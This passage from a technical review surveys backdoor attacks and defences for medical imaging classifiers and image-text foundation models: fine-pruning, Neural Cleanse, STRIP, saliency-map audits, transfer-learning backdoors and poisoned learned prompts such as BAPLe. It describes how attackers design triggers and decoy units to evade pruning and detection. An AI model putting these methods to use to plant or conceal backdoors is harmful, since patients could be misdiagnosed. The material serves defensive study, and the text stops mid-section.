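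### Removing inactive units and retraining

A hospital could also skip detection and try to repair the model anyway. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from an observation about backdoored networks, that some units respond strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to clean images. A unit here is one feature map. The method has three steps:

1. Run the trusted images through the network and record each unit's average activation in the last convolutional layer.
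2. Switch off the units one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the trusted images falls by more than a set amount, such as 4 percentage points.
3. Fine-tune what is left, which means training it a little more on trusted images at a low learning rate.

The third step, training on clean images, restores some of the lost accuracy but may leave the backdoor in place if used alone. Training changes a weight only if the weight affects the output, and the weights of a unit that stays at zero on every clean image don't affect the output.

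| Network | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

Any wrong answer counts as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which partly explains why it still succeeds so often. In all three networks, pruning had to remove between 68 and 82 percent of the units before the backdoor stopped working.

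An attacker who controls training can design a backdoor to withstand pruning. Liu and colleagues did this by removing the inactive units, training the backdoor into the remaining ones and then restoring the inactive units as decoys. Pruning alone failed on the face network because it disabled the backdoor only after accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23 percent. Adding the fine-tuning step still reduced attack success to zero, because the backdoor shared units with ordinary recognition and training on clean images could change those units.

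Studies conflict on whether fine-tuning alone removes a backdoor. It did so completely for the face network in the table, but Wang, Yao and colleagues found that retraining on clean data left attack success at 93 percent or more on four networks, including a face recogniser of the same design. They retrained for a single pass, whereas Liu and colleagues continued until the network stopped improving, and the triggers also differed. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argues that carefully designed fine-tuning is sufficient and needs few resources. On X-rays, retraining on clean data weakened the backdoors that Matsuo and Takemoto planted in COVID-Net but didn't remove the targeted ones.

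For fine-pruning on DenseNet121, it would make more sense to prune among all 1,024 feature maps that reach the output layer than among only those from the last convolutional layer. That layer supplies just 32 of the maps, and the trigger's signal could be in any of the others.

Pruning can also damage the detection of rare diseases. Among 500 trusted X-rays with the same mix of findings as ChestX-ray14, about one would show a hernia. A unit that responds only to hernias would have an average activation near zero, so pruning would remove it as readily as a unit that responds to the trigger. The mean AUROC over 14 findings would barely change, so the hospital might not notice the damage. It would need extra examples of each rare finding to choose which units to prune and to check the result.

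### Results on medical images

Feng and colleagues tried all three defences on the ResNet50 they had trained to classify skin photographs. Their own trigger, frequency blending, was the hardest to defend against.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse index (flagged above 2) | STRIP | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | – | – |
| White patch | 2.56 | Detected | Below 10% with 40% of units removed |
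| Faint overlay | 1.68 | Detected | Fell sharply with 40% removed |
| Smooth warp | 1.89 | Missed | – |
| Frequency blending | 1.26 | Missed | Above 90% with 80% removed |

Neural Cleanse flagged only the patch. It searches for a small patch that activates the backdoor, and there may be none for the other three triggers, which alter nearly the whole image. STRIP caught the patch and the overlay but missed the warping and frequency triggers. It blends each image with others, which probably disrupts those two triggers and would explain the misses.

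The fine-pruning result is less conclusive than it looks because the test, as described, includes only the pruning. A defender would fine-tune the model afterwards, and fine-tuning accounted for much of the defense's effect against the decoy attack above. The Neural Cleanse figures are single values with no range, and the problem has only eight classes, so the gap between 1.89 and the threshold of 2 means little.

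There is less evidence on chest X-rays. ShrinkPad, described earlier, weakened some triggers and not others. Training with "friendly noise" adds as much noise to each training image as possible without changing the model's prediction, to mask any poison. It has worked well on ordinary pictures but gave limited test accuracy on chest X-rays. A hospital couldn't use it to repair a finished model, because it is applied during training.

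In one experiment, a classifier separated clean chest X-ray models from poisoned ones with an AUROC of 0.86. It used explanation-based features, which summarise which parts of an image influenced a model's predictions. The poisoning was label flipping, which changes labels but adds no trigger. A model trained on flipped labels makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and its explanations may change for that reason. A backdoored model is supposed to treat ordinary images normally, so the 0.86 doesn't establish how well the method detects backdoors.

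### Several findings in one image

In their 2021 workshop paper, Nwadike and colleagues wrote that all existing defences were tailored to problems with one class per image and so couldn't be extended to their multi-label attack. They didn't test any of them. Some of the published formulas do assume one class per image, but the claim is too strong about the methods themselves.

Pruning and fine-tuning can be used unchanged on a classifier that gives an image several labels, since neither depends on the number of labels, but they may not remove the backdoor. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) describes both as directly applicable to other tasks and tests them on a network that finds many objects in one picture. Neither removed the backdoor. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean test images, the detector's average precision on triggered images was still below 15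 percent, and pruning lowered it.

Neural Cleanse needs a new loss, which for finding c could be −log p_c to make the finding appear or −log(1 − p_c) to make it disappear. Running both searches for each of 14 findings takes 28 searches. *TIJO* (2023) suggests that this kind of extension is practical. It searches for triggers in models that take both images and text, by trying every possible answer and picking the one with the lowest loss.

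The 28 results would be harder to judge than to obtain. The index relies on clean classes needing patches of roughly similar size, but fluid may need a far smaller patch than a hernia, and hiding a finding is a different task from creating one. Searching for a patch that hides a finding also requires trusted images that show it.

The index fails completely for a binary classifier, such as the version of CheXNet trained on pneumonia alone. If the two patch sizes are 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both sizes are 40 away from it. The median distance is then also 40, and both classes get an index of 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67. Any two different sizes give this same index, so the test can never flag such a model.

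STRIP's formula only works if the probabilities add up to one, which isn't true of DenseNet121's separate outputs. Calculating the entropy of each finding separately can reverse the result. A clean X-ray with a hernia probability of 0.002 has an entropy of 0.02 bits. If a trigger raises the probability to 0.98, the entropy is 0.14 bits, so the clean image looks more suspicious because its entropy is lower. Checking whether a high probability survives the blending might work better. That wouldn't help against a trigger that hides disease, because a low probability is normal for most findings on most X-rays.

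By 2024, Lee, Tsai and colleagues had designed a defence specifically for multi-label photographs, so the claim no longer described the field. Less has changed in practice for chest X-rays. There appears to be no published test of Neural Cleanse, STRIP or fine-pruning on a backdoored DenseNet121 that reports several findings per X-ray.

### More than one target, or a large trigger

Nwadike and colleagues also wrote that most defences fail if the attacker targets more than one label. Some earlier results and later ones are more favourable. Neural Cleanse could detect separate backdoors for up to 3 of 10 digits or 24 of 65 faces. With more labels targeted, the small patches that it looks for were no longer unusual. When ten triggers each targeted a different CIFAR-10 class, STRIP missed at most 0.1 percent of the triggered images in any class. If several triggers lead to the same label, Neural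 Cleanse tends to find one at a time. Disabling nine such triggers in a traffic sign classifier took three rounds of searching and repair.

Trigger size is a more serious limit for Neural Cleanse. On traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide, it stopped working when the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. The 3-by-3-pixel black patch in the DenseNet121 experiment is far below any such limit, so the search might well find it, but it might miss an overlay that covers the whole X-ray.

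Newer methods try to avoid assuming that the trigger is a small patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier searches look for a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change of image style. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) proposed a single search that covers several kinds of trigger. *BEAGLE* (2023) reports that scanning for triggers becomes ineffective when the defender doesn't know the details of the attack, as is normal for a hospital. Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude that these searches work on reusable patches but work poorly when the trigger differs from image to image or when the attacker has edited the weights directly.

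### Why published results look too good

In 2025, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and then ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73 percent of the defences had been tried on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20 percent on ImageNet. The most common attacks in these tests were the visible patch and the overlay, both from 2017. About 58 percent of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and only around 5 percent reported the defence's running time.

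Each of these choices tends to make a defence look better than it is. A trigger is easy to tell apart from everything else in a small picture with ten classes, and many defences were designed to stop old patch attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence can also change the result greatly. Pruning removed a backdoor with almost no damage to the network, but under the decoy attack it ruined the network before it removed the backdoor.

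Abad and colleagues used four networks, including DenseNet121, but no medical images. The next table covers the five defences in their CIFAR-100 comparison that work on a trained model. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. The figures in the table are averages over several attacks and networks.

| Defence | Attack success, 1% poisoning | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoning | Clean accuracy, no backdoor |
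|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| Scale-Up | 62.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

AIBD stopped nearly all attacks but left the network wrong 97 percent of the time, so a paper that reported only attack success could make it look nearly perfect. BadExpert kept the network accurate but left most of the backdoor working. NAD was the best compromise, although a third of the attacks still succeeded.

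On ImageNet, whose images are closer in size to DenseNet121's usual input, only Metasift combined good clean accuracy with near-zero attack success on average. Metasift works on the training data before training starts, so a hospital that receives only the model can't use it. Some of the other defences may be better than these results suggest, because Abad and colleagues used each one's default settings and think tuning would probably have improved several. But a hospital would have trouble tuning them, since it has no triggered images to tune them on.

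The researchers also poisoned ten networks to test whether Neural Cleanse and two similar searches could detect the backdoors. The searches detected successful patch attacks across different networks but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. UNICORN, one of the three, couldn't process single-channel greyscale images without modification. Copying the grey X-ray into three channels, as the usual DenseNet121 set-up does, should avoid this problem.

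The same defence can also give different results by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one patch attack ten times, attack success after the defence varied widely for more than half of the defences they tested, while clean accuracy mostly stayed stable. A single successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another model.

The last column of the table may matter most to a hospital, because most of the models it buys will probably have no backdoor, and repairing those can only reduce their accuracy. Most of the 183 papers didn't discuss how their defence affects a clean model.

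## Whether saliency maps reveal a hidden trigger

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. Making one doesn't change the model, so it can't harm a clean classifier the way a repair can. Saliency maps also fit the way radiologists work. If the model reports a pneumothorax and the map highlights a white square in the corner instead of the edge of the lung, the radiologist has an obvious reason to doubt the report.

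The evidence supports the claim that a heat map can help someone who already suspects a particular image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria call heat maps the usual answer to the opacity of medical classifiers (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, 2026). Nwadike and colleagues made a broader claim after poisoning DenseNet121, calling explainability "indispensable" because it can locate a trigger.

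### How the maps are made

The simplest kind is gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced for this type of network. It measures how much the score for a finding would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

M_ij = |∂z_c / ∂x_ij|

Here x_ij is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and z_c is the pre-sigmoid score for finding c. One backward pass gives the value for every pixel, so the map has the same resolution as the input image. A related method, Input×Gradient, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness.

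Radiology papers more often use Grad-CAM, which works on the feature maps of a chosen layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂z_c / ∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

A^k is the kth feature map and Z is its number of cells. The weight α_k is the average effect that raising a value in that map has on the score. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result shows only evidence for the finding.

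On the last layer of DenseNet121 the calculation is simple, because the network averages each feature map and multiplies the average by an output weight. Suppose only two feature maps matter, with output weights of 2 and −1. In a cell where their values are 3 and 1, the evidence is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. In a cell where they are 0 and 4, it is −4, which the ReLU step changes to zero in the heat map. Before that step, the average of all the cells plus a constant equals the score z. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is a spatial rearrangement of the score and not an independent check on it.

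The map is also coarse. For a 224-pixel image, the last layer has a 7-by-7 grid of cells, each corresponding to a 32-by-32-pixel square. Software enlarges the grid smoothly to cover the X-ray, which makes the map look more precise than it is. A 3-by-3-pixel patch fills less than 1 percent of one square. Each cell also responds to pixels well outside its own square, which helps explain how Zech and colleagues could identify the source hospital from most of the 49 cells individually.

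Guided Grad-CAM is meant to restore the detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map. Another option is to apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer.

### Heat maps of the poisoned DenseNet121

Nwadike and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for both a late and an earlier layer. They mapped one X-ray with and without the black patch in its centre, after 1, 4 and 12 epochs of training. In the last convolutional layer, the map of the clean version was brightest over the middle of the lungs. In the patched version, the bright area moved toward the breastbone, where the patch was.

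The shift was sharper in a middle layer, the 207th of the 287 their software counted. They chose it because its feature maps had the same dimensions as the last layer's, so a finer grid can't explain the difference. They attribute the difference to the small patch being a simple visual feature, which earlier layers detect better. The effect was clearer after 1 and 4 epochs than after 12, so it may be weaker in a fully trained model.

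These pictures show that Grad-CAM can respond to a trigger in DenseNet121, but not how often it does, because the paper gives no detection rate over a set of images. Nwadike and colleagues also had an easier task than a radiologist, who would have only the altered X-ray. They knew where the patch was and could put the clean and altered versions side by side.

Whether a saliency map looks suspicious also depends on where the trigger is and which condition the model reports. Highlighting over the breastbone looks wrong if the model reports a collapsed lung but would look reasonable for an enlarged heart. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a trigger placed where a doctor would expect to see disease, and no radiologists took part in the study.

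Results for patch triggers are similar in photographs. In *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of traffic signs and everyday objects highlighted the area around the added patches, then highlighted the object again after a defence removed the trigger.

### Three triggers on brain scans and skin photographs

Nikulins and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of heat maps on backdoored medical classifiers, but they did not use chest X-rays or DenseNets.

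They used slices of brain MRI scans, labelled by whether a tumour was visible, and photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. On the brain scans they tried two triggers, both of which made the network report a tumour. One raised every black background pixel from 0 to 1, a change too small to see. The other shifted pixels by distances set by Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, and so distorted the image slightly.

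For the skin photographs, Nikulins and colleagues used a trigger that was already in the data, the pen marks doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a lesion. Of the 335 photographs with pen marks, 294 were benign, and the team labelled all 335 as malignant.

| Trigger | Images | Network | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background value | Brain MRI | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% |
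| Background value | Brain MRI | ViT-B/16 | 100% | – |
| Background value | Brain MRI | EfficientNet-B0 | 100% | – |
| Noise displacement | Brain MRI | ResNet-50 | 96% | 97% |
| Pen marks | Skin photographs | ResNet-50 | 96% | 95% |

They describe the poisoning rate as 10 percent throughout. For the pen marks, this means 10 percent of the malignant class, or 5 percent of the 6,700 images in the dataset.

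The background trigger depends on exact pixel values. Nikulins and colleagues trained without ordinary rescaling and warn that it can erase the trigger. The trigger may therefore transfer poorly to chest X-rays, which usually go through windowing and conversion first.

When a brain scan with no tumour contained the background trigger, the poisoned ResNet-50 predicted a tumour with complete confidence. Of the three kinds of heat map, only gradient saliency highlighted the altered background. Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient highlighted other regions, so a person who used either would have missed the cause. Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which was only 1 for the trigger, so the background would have looked dark even if the gradient there was large.

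Gradient saliency also highlighted part of the background on a scan with a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues interpret this as the network's test for the backdoor. If they are right, a defender could find signs of a backdoor without a triggered image. But gradient maps are often noisy, and ruling out noise would require a map from an unpoisoned network.

All three methods highlighted the pen marks, most clearly in the gradient saliency map, and the lesion itself hardly registered.

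Nikulins and colleagues then tested the maps numerically with deletion and insertion curves, using 25 test images for each trigger. For a deletion curve, they replaced pixels with a neutral background, 250 at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded the network's confidence after each step. If the map is right, confidence falls early. An insertion curve starts from the neutral background and adds pixels in the same order, so confidence should rise early.

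- With the background trigger, confidence fell late and rose gradually. The trigger was spread over so many pixels that removing some of them left enough to activate the backdoor.
- With noise displacement, the curves were erratic. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that the distortion lay over the same pixels as the real anatomy, so the maps couldn't separate the two.
- With pen marks, the deletion curves changed abruptly, which they interpret as correct localisation by all three methods.

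The pen-mark result is hard to interpret because the neutral background was a white image, which the network classified as malignant with 100 percent confidence. An insertion curve therefore started at the high malignancy score it was supposed to rise to. Nikulins and colleagues also tried several backgrounds for each trigger and kept the one that performed best, which probably makes the maps look better than they are. They found gradient saliency the most stable method overall, but 25 images and one network are little evidence for preferring it on X-rays.

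### Tags and stripes added to radiographs

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) studied shortcuts in chest X-ray classifiers in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained ResNet50 to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert images after adding an artificial cue to between 20 and 100 percent of the positive cases. The cue was a hospital tag in a lower corner, a set of bright vertical lines or a dark slanting edge across the bottom. The labels stayed correct, so this was effectively clean-label poisoning, though at a far higher rate than an attacker would want.

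They measured what share of the cue's pixels fell within the highest-scoring 10 percent of each saliency map, using only X-rays whose prediction changed when they added the cue. Grad-CAM and another gradient-based method did poorly. The other method, guided backpropagation, scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue.

SHAP hides combinations of regions to estimate how much each region contributes to the prediction. It was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Only Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own maps, highlighted the lines in a form a person could interpret. A hospital could run SHAP on an existing DenseNet121, but it would have to replace the model to use Attri-Net.

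*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) adapts B-cos networks, which also have built-in maps, to chest X-rays. The maps located pneumonia better than Grad-CAM did on a standard network, but nobody seems to have tested them with a trigger.

False alarms are another problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a tag, stripes or a background blur to hand and knee radiographs. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into the class linked to that cue. This percentage is equivalent to an attack success rate. They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

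Gradient saliency on tagged hand radiographs had a similarity of 0.65 when the network relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the tag caused the prediction. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers were faulty because they relied on an artificial cue. Participants who were not warned about such cues and saw no explanation gave sound and faulty classifiers the same median rating, 4 out of 5. Unwarned participants who saw gradient heat maps gave faulty classifiers a median of 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Warned participants did no better with heat maps, rating sound classifiers 4 and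 faulty ones 3. The only group that rejected the faulty classifiers had been warned and used a different tool, which tests whether a model responds to a concept the user names in advance.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that explanations often contain substantial information about such cues in a form that people can't see. If so, software that analyses the maps might detect the cues better than a person who glances at them.

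### Ordinary errors and ordinary maps

Even without an attack, DenseNet121's heat maps do not reliably show where disease is. Chapagai and colleagues trained the network on ChestX-ray14 and tested its Grad-CAM maps on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined on CheXpert images. The brightest point fell inside the outline 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for the point that other radiologists marked as most representative. Accuracy depended heavily on the finding. The maps located an enlarged heart on 96 percent of ChestX-ray14 images but thickening of the lung's lining on only 5 percent of images from Vietnam.

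Saliency maps did little to distinguish correct predictions from false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues scored each positive prediction by how strongly the heat concentrated on the chest. This score ranked correct predictions above false alarms with an AUROC of 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Vietnam. The network's confidence did better, at 0.61 to 0.69, but it would not help against a backdoor that produces false predictions with near certainty.

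Their data suggest one practical check. For fewer than 3 percent of DenseNet121's positive predictions, the saliency map was less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be. Software could flag those few X-rays for review with little extra work, and they might include some with a trigger in the corner. This check would miss a trigger over the lungs, and nobody appears to have tried it on a poisoned model.

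Other studies of the reliability of saliency maps are mostly discouraging. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods, and each failed at least one criterion, such as giving consistent maps after retraining. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays matched radiologists' eye movements less well than the radiologists matched one another.

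Saliency maps also highlight harmless artefacts. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correct predictions by *PulmoX-Net*, a different chest X-ray classifier, and in 9 percent they saw signs that artefacts had influenced the prediction. At that rate, if a hospital's model made 2,000 positive predictions a month and a trigger caused ten of them, about 180 of the other maps would highlight an artefact. Staff would soon get used to seeing artefacts highlighted.

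### Triggers that a map can't show

A trigger made from a faint overlay, a frequency change or a warp has no single location, so at best the saliency map would be bright over much of the chest, as it also would be for widespread disease. A small patch is confined to one spot, but an attacker can put it where the target disease normally appears.

A trigger that hides disease is even harder to see on a saliency map. It lowers the finding's score, and Grad-CAM's ReLU step removes the negative values that would show this. Keeping those values would solve the problem, and mapping the "No Finding" output might too, if the model has one. But hospital software that draws maps only for the findings a model reports would show nothing for a finding the model missed.

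An attacker who controls the training can also make the network produce misleading heat maps while keeping most of its accuracy, as Heo, Joo and Moon showed in 2019.

Even a good saliency map can reveal a trigger only if it is made from an image that contains the trigger. One common audit averages many maps to see which regions a model relies on. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* did this with two batches of 200 random chest X-rays and found that the highlighted areas were mainly over the lungs. Averaging can reveal a widespread shortcut, but it would miss a backdoor, because a random batch will probably contain no triggered images, and a single one would contribute only half a percent of the average.

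### What happens when radiologists use the maps

No published study appears to have tested radiologists reading triggered chest X-rays with heat maps. The closest evidence may be a randomised study of clinicians that Chapagai and colleagues cite, in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. A backdoored model is also systematically wrong, though only on some images.

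*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps, then reread them with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they read about 25 percent faster. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same images twice. The model was also usually right, so the study did not measure whether the maps help people reject wrong predictions.

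In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists judged 160 chest X-rays, first with the model's prediction alone and then with a heat map. Twenty of the maps were artificial, with ten drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax and ten random. Researchers could adapt this design by adding triggered X-rays to measure how often a map leads a radiologist to overrule a false prediction.

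### Using a map in an audit

Until someone runs that test, hospitals have no good reason to rely on heat maps for routine protection. Heat maps are more useful for investigating an X-ray when the model's output clearly contradicts the radiologist's reading. Because the methods fail in different ways, the investigator should compare several, including gradient saliency, SHAP and Grad-CAM on an earlier layer.

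A bright region on a saliency map needs a separate test. SentiNet copies the region onto other images and checks whether it changes their predictions. A real nodule might also raise the score when copied, so a radiologist has to look at what the region contains. If it shows no disease but still makes the model report pneumothorax on many normal X-rays, the model has learned a cue with no medical meaning. The test can't show whether an attacker planted the cue or the model picked it up by accident, but either is a reason to stop using the model for that finding.

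## Backdoors carried by reused weights and prompts

A hospital can check every X-ray and label in its own training set and still end up with a backdoored model. A new DenseNet121 nearly always starts from weights that someone else trained, and those weights may already contain a backdoor. Newer systems that adapt a foundation model often use a short learned prompt, a small file that can also carry a backdoor.

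### How much of a downloaded network changes

People download pretrained weights because they improve performance. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), DenseNet121 had a lower AUROC when trained from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, both on CheXpert and on X-rays from another hospital. Most of the COVID-19 classifiers reviewed in *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images* started from a pretrained network, and two groups used CheXNet.

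Several groups can also train the same weights in turn. *Detection and Visualisation of Pneumoconiosis Using an Ensemble of Multi-Dimensional Deep Features* adapted CheXNet, itself built on ImageNet weights, to a small set of X-rays showing lung disease caused by dust. Tampering with either earlier set of weights might have affected the final model.

Whether a backdoor gets that far depends partly on how many layers the new user retrains. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* trained every layer of its DenseNet121 on chest X-rays. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, loaded TorchXRayVision weights into a DenseNet121, trained a new output layer, and then unfroze only the last block. If that block was the fourth dense block, about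 69 percent of the downloaded weights never changed.

Frozen layers can preserve a backdoor. If they turn a triggered image into nearly the same activations as a genuine image of the target class, the later layers can't distinguish the two, however long they train. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker needs the downloaded model but not its training data. On brain MRI scans, the trigger worked 93 percent of the time.

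Retraining all of a model's weights can remove some backdoors, but not one in the code that defines the network's structure. Full retraining was long considered a good remedy, and the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that it virtually eliminated an early kind of backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) took models trained on German traffic signs and retrained them on Belgian ones. An ordinary backdoor slowly faded, but one built into the architecture remained after many epochs.

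### How an image-text model reads an X-ray

DenseNet121 has a fixed output for each finding. An image-text model instead has two networks, called encoders. One turns the X-ray into a list of numbers, or vector, and the other does the same for a written description of each possible answer. The model chooses the description whose vector points in the direction most similar to the image's, as measured by cosine similarity:

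sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose for illustration that the X-ray's vector is (0.8, 0.6), the vector for "a chest X-ray of pneumonia" is (0.6, 0.8), and the vector for "a chest X-ray of healthy lungs" is (1, 0). All three have length 1, so their cosine similarity is just the dot product. It is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for pneumonia and 0.80 for healthy lungs, so the model predicts pneumonia.

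The model's answer depends on the prompt's wording, and finding good wording by hand is slow. Prompt learning replaces the words "a chest X-ray of" with a few trainable vectors and keeps the disease names. Both encoders stay frozen. The user needs only a few dozen labelled images per class, and the learned vectors are small enough to share easily.

A poisoned prompt moves the text vectors so that ordinary X-rays still match the right description, but X-rays with the trigger match the one the attacker chose. If a trigger changed the image vector above to (0.96, 0.28), its similarity to pneumonia would fall to 0.80 and its similarity to healthy lungs would rise to 0.96.

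### The MedCLIP study

In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked MedCLIP, a foundation model for chest X-rays that combines images and text. The attacker downloads the model, trains it further on poisoned data and posts the altered copy on a public site. Wang, Nepal and colleagues had earlier attacked pretrained medical models, but not ones that combine images and text.

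MedCLIP's training method magnifies the effect of false labels. It matches an X-ray with any report in the same training batch that has a similar label, not only with the patient's own report. One false label can therefore pair an image with many wrong texts. Consistent with this explanation, the attack was much weaker when each batch held a single image. It approached full strength with four images per batch.

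Jin, Huang and colleagues tested two versions of MedCLIP, one with a ResNet image encoder and one with a vision transformer. They used two triggers, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels (about 2 percent of the image) and frequency blending with an everyday photograph. The table gives results for their strongest method.

| X-rays and trigger | ResNet, success | ResNet, clean accuracy | Transformer, success | Transformer, clean accuracy |
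|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, patch | 99.5% | 79.7% | 99.4% | 79.3% |
| COVID-19, frequency blending | 99.3% | 73.5% | 100% | 77.4% |
| Pneumonia, patch | 63.2% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 75.5% |
| Pneumonia, frequency blending | 99.2% | 72.4% | 100% | 72.4% |

The patch may have had very little effect on the pneumonia dataset. Half of the images showed pneumonia and half didn't, so if the success rate counts both halves, a model with no backdoor would score around 50 percent. Frequency blending worked well on both datasets, which adds to the limited evidence that this trigger works on chest X-rays.

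The study is good evidence that someone can plant a backdoor in MedCLIP, but not that a tiny number of false labels is enough, because the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much data was mislabelled. According to the abstract, mislabelling 0.05 percent of the data gives 99 percent success. The conclusion gives 5 percent, and the appendix lists a proportion of 0.2 for the patch on COVID-19 images, which means 20 percent in the published algorithm.

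Three defences did little against the patch on COVID-19 images. Distorting each image before classification reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8 to 98.1 percent. A program trained to distinguish clean from backdoored models was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. PatchGuard, which masks suspicious regions, reduced accuracy on clean images to 37 percent.

### BAPLe

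Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, were the first to plant a backdoor in a medical foundation model through prompt learning alone. In their main scenario, a hospital sends a few labelled images to an outside company and asks for a prompt suited to its task. The company returns a prompt that works well but contains a backdoor. The attack doesn't change the foundation model's weights, so checking them would not reveal the backdoor.

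The attack used 32 images per class and a stated poisoning rate of 5 percent, although the paper's example of 8 images out of 288 is closer to 3 percent. The trigger combined a 24-by-24-pixel patch with faint noise over the whole image. Training adjusted the noise along with the prompt. On three chest X-ray datasets, the attack's success rate was 96.5 to 99.4 percent with MedCLIP and 99.6 to 100 percent with BioMedCLIP, a model trained on a wide range of medical images and captions.

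Clean accuracy usually stayed within 2 percentage points of an unpoisoned prompt's or exceeded it. The exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC-CXR, where it fell from 58.5 to 47.2 percent, low enough that a hospital would hesitate to use the model even without knowing about the backdoor.

The noise matters more for MedCLIP than for BioMedCLIP. With a plain patch and a poisoned prompt, the attack succeeded only 28 to 51 percent of the time on MedCLIP, compared with 94 to 100 percent on BioMedCLIP. Like X-Mark's marks, the noise is partly an adversarial example, so it might fool the model somewhat even with a clean prompt. Hanif and colleagues don't report testing this.

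The attack was less effective when the training set was very small. On tissue images with PLIP, a pathology model, it almost never worked with two images per class but succeeded 54 percent of the time with four. With 32 images per class, raising the poisoning rate from 1 percent to 3 percent increased the attack's success rate from 59 percent to 95 percent.

### Moving a poisoned prompt to another model

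A prompt posted online may be used with a different foundation model from the one it was made for. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAPLe++* whether the backdoor still works in that case. They used the same four models as the original study: MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP for chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet for histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. They used three datasets for each image type. Their repeat of the original attack succeeded 99.1 to 100 percent of the time on X-rays and 82 to 98 percent on tissue.

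They then took the prompt and trigger from one model and used them on another without any further training. Two measures describe the result:

- Clean Accuracy Difference (CAD) is the receiving model's accuracy with a prompt trained on it, minus its accuracy with the transferred prompt.
- Backdoor Accuracy Difference (BAD) is the success rate of an attack built on the receiving model, minus that of the transferred attack.

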